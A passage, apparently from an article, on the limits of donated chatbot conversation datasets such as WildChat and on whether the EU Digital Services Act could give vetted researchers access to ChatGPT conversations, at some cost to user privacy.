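Donated conversations fill only some of the gaps. Kempermann and colleagues recommend collections like WildChat but warn that their coverage and representativeness are limited. OpenAI's forecasts were weaker with WildChat than with its own conversations, but the WildChat conversations were also older, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from these limits.

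European law might eventually let outsiders study a broader sample. Kempermann and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to individual users' interactions with the largest online services, which could include ChatGPT if regulators classify it as a very large search engine. Such access could show how the company's review pool differs from ordinary use, but it would also let more strangers read conversations like the nurse's.
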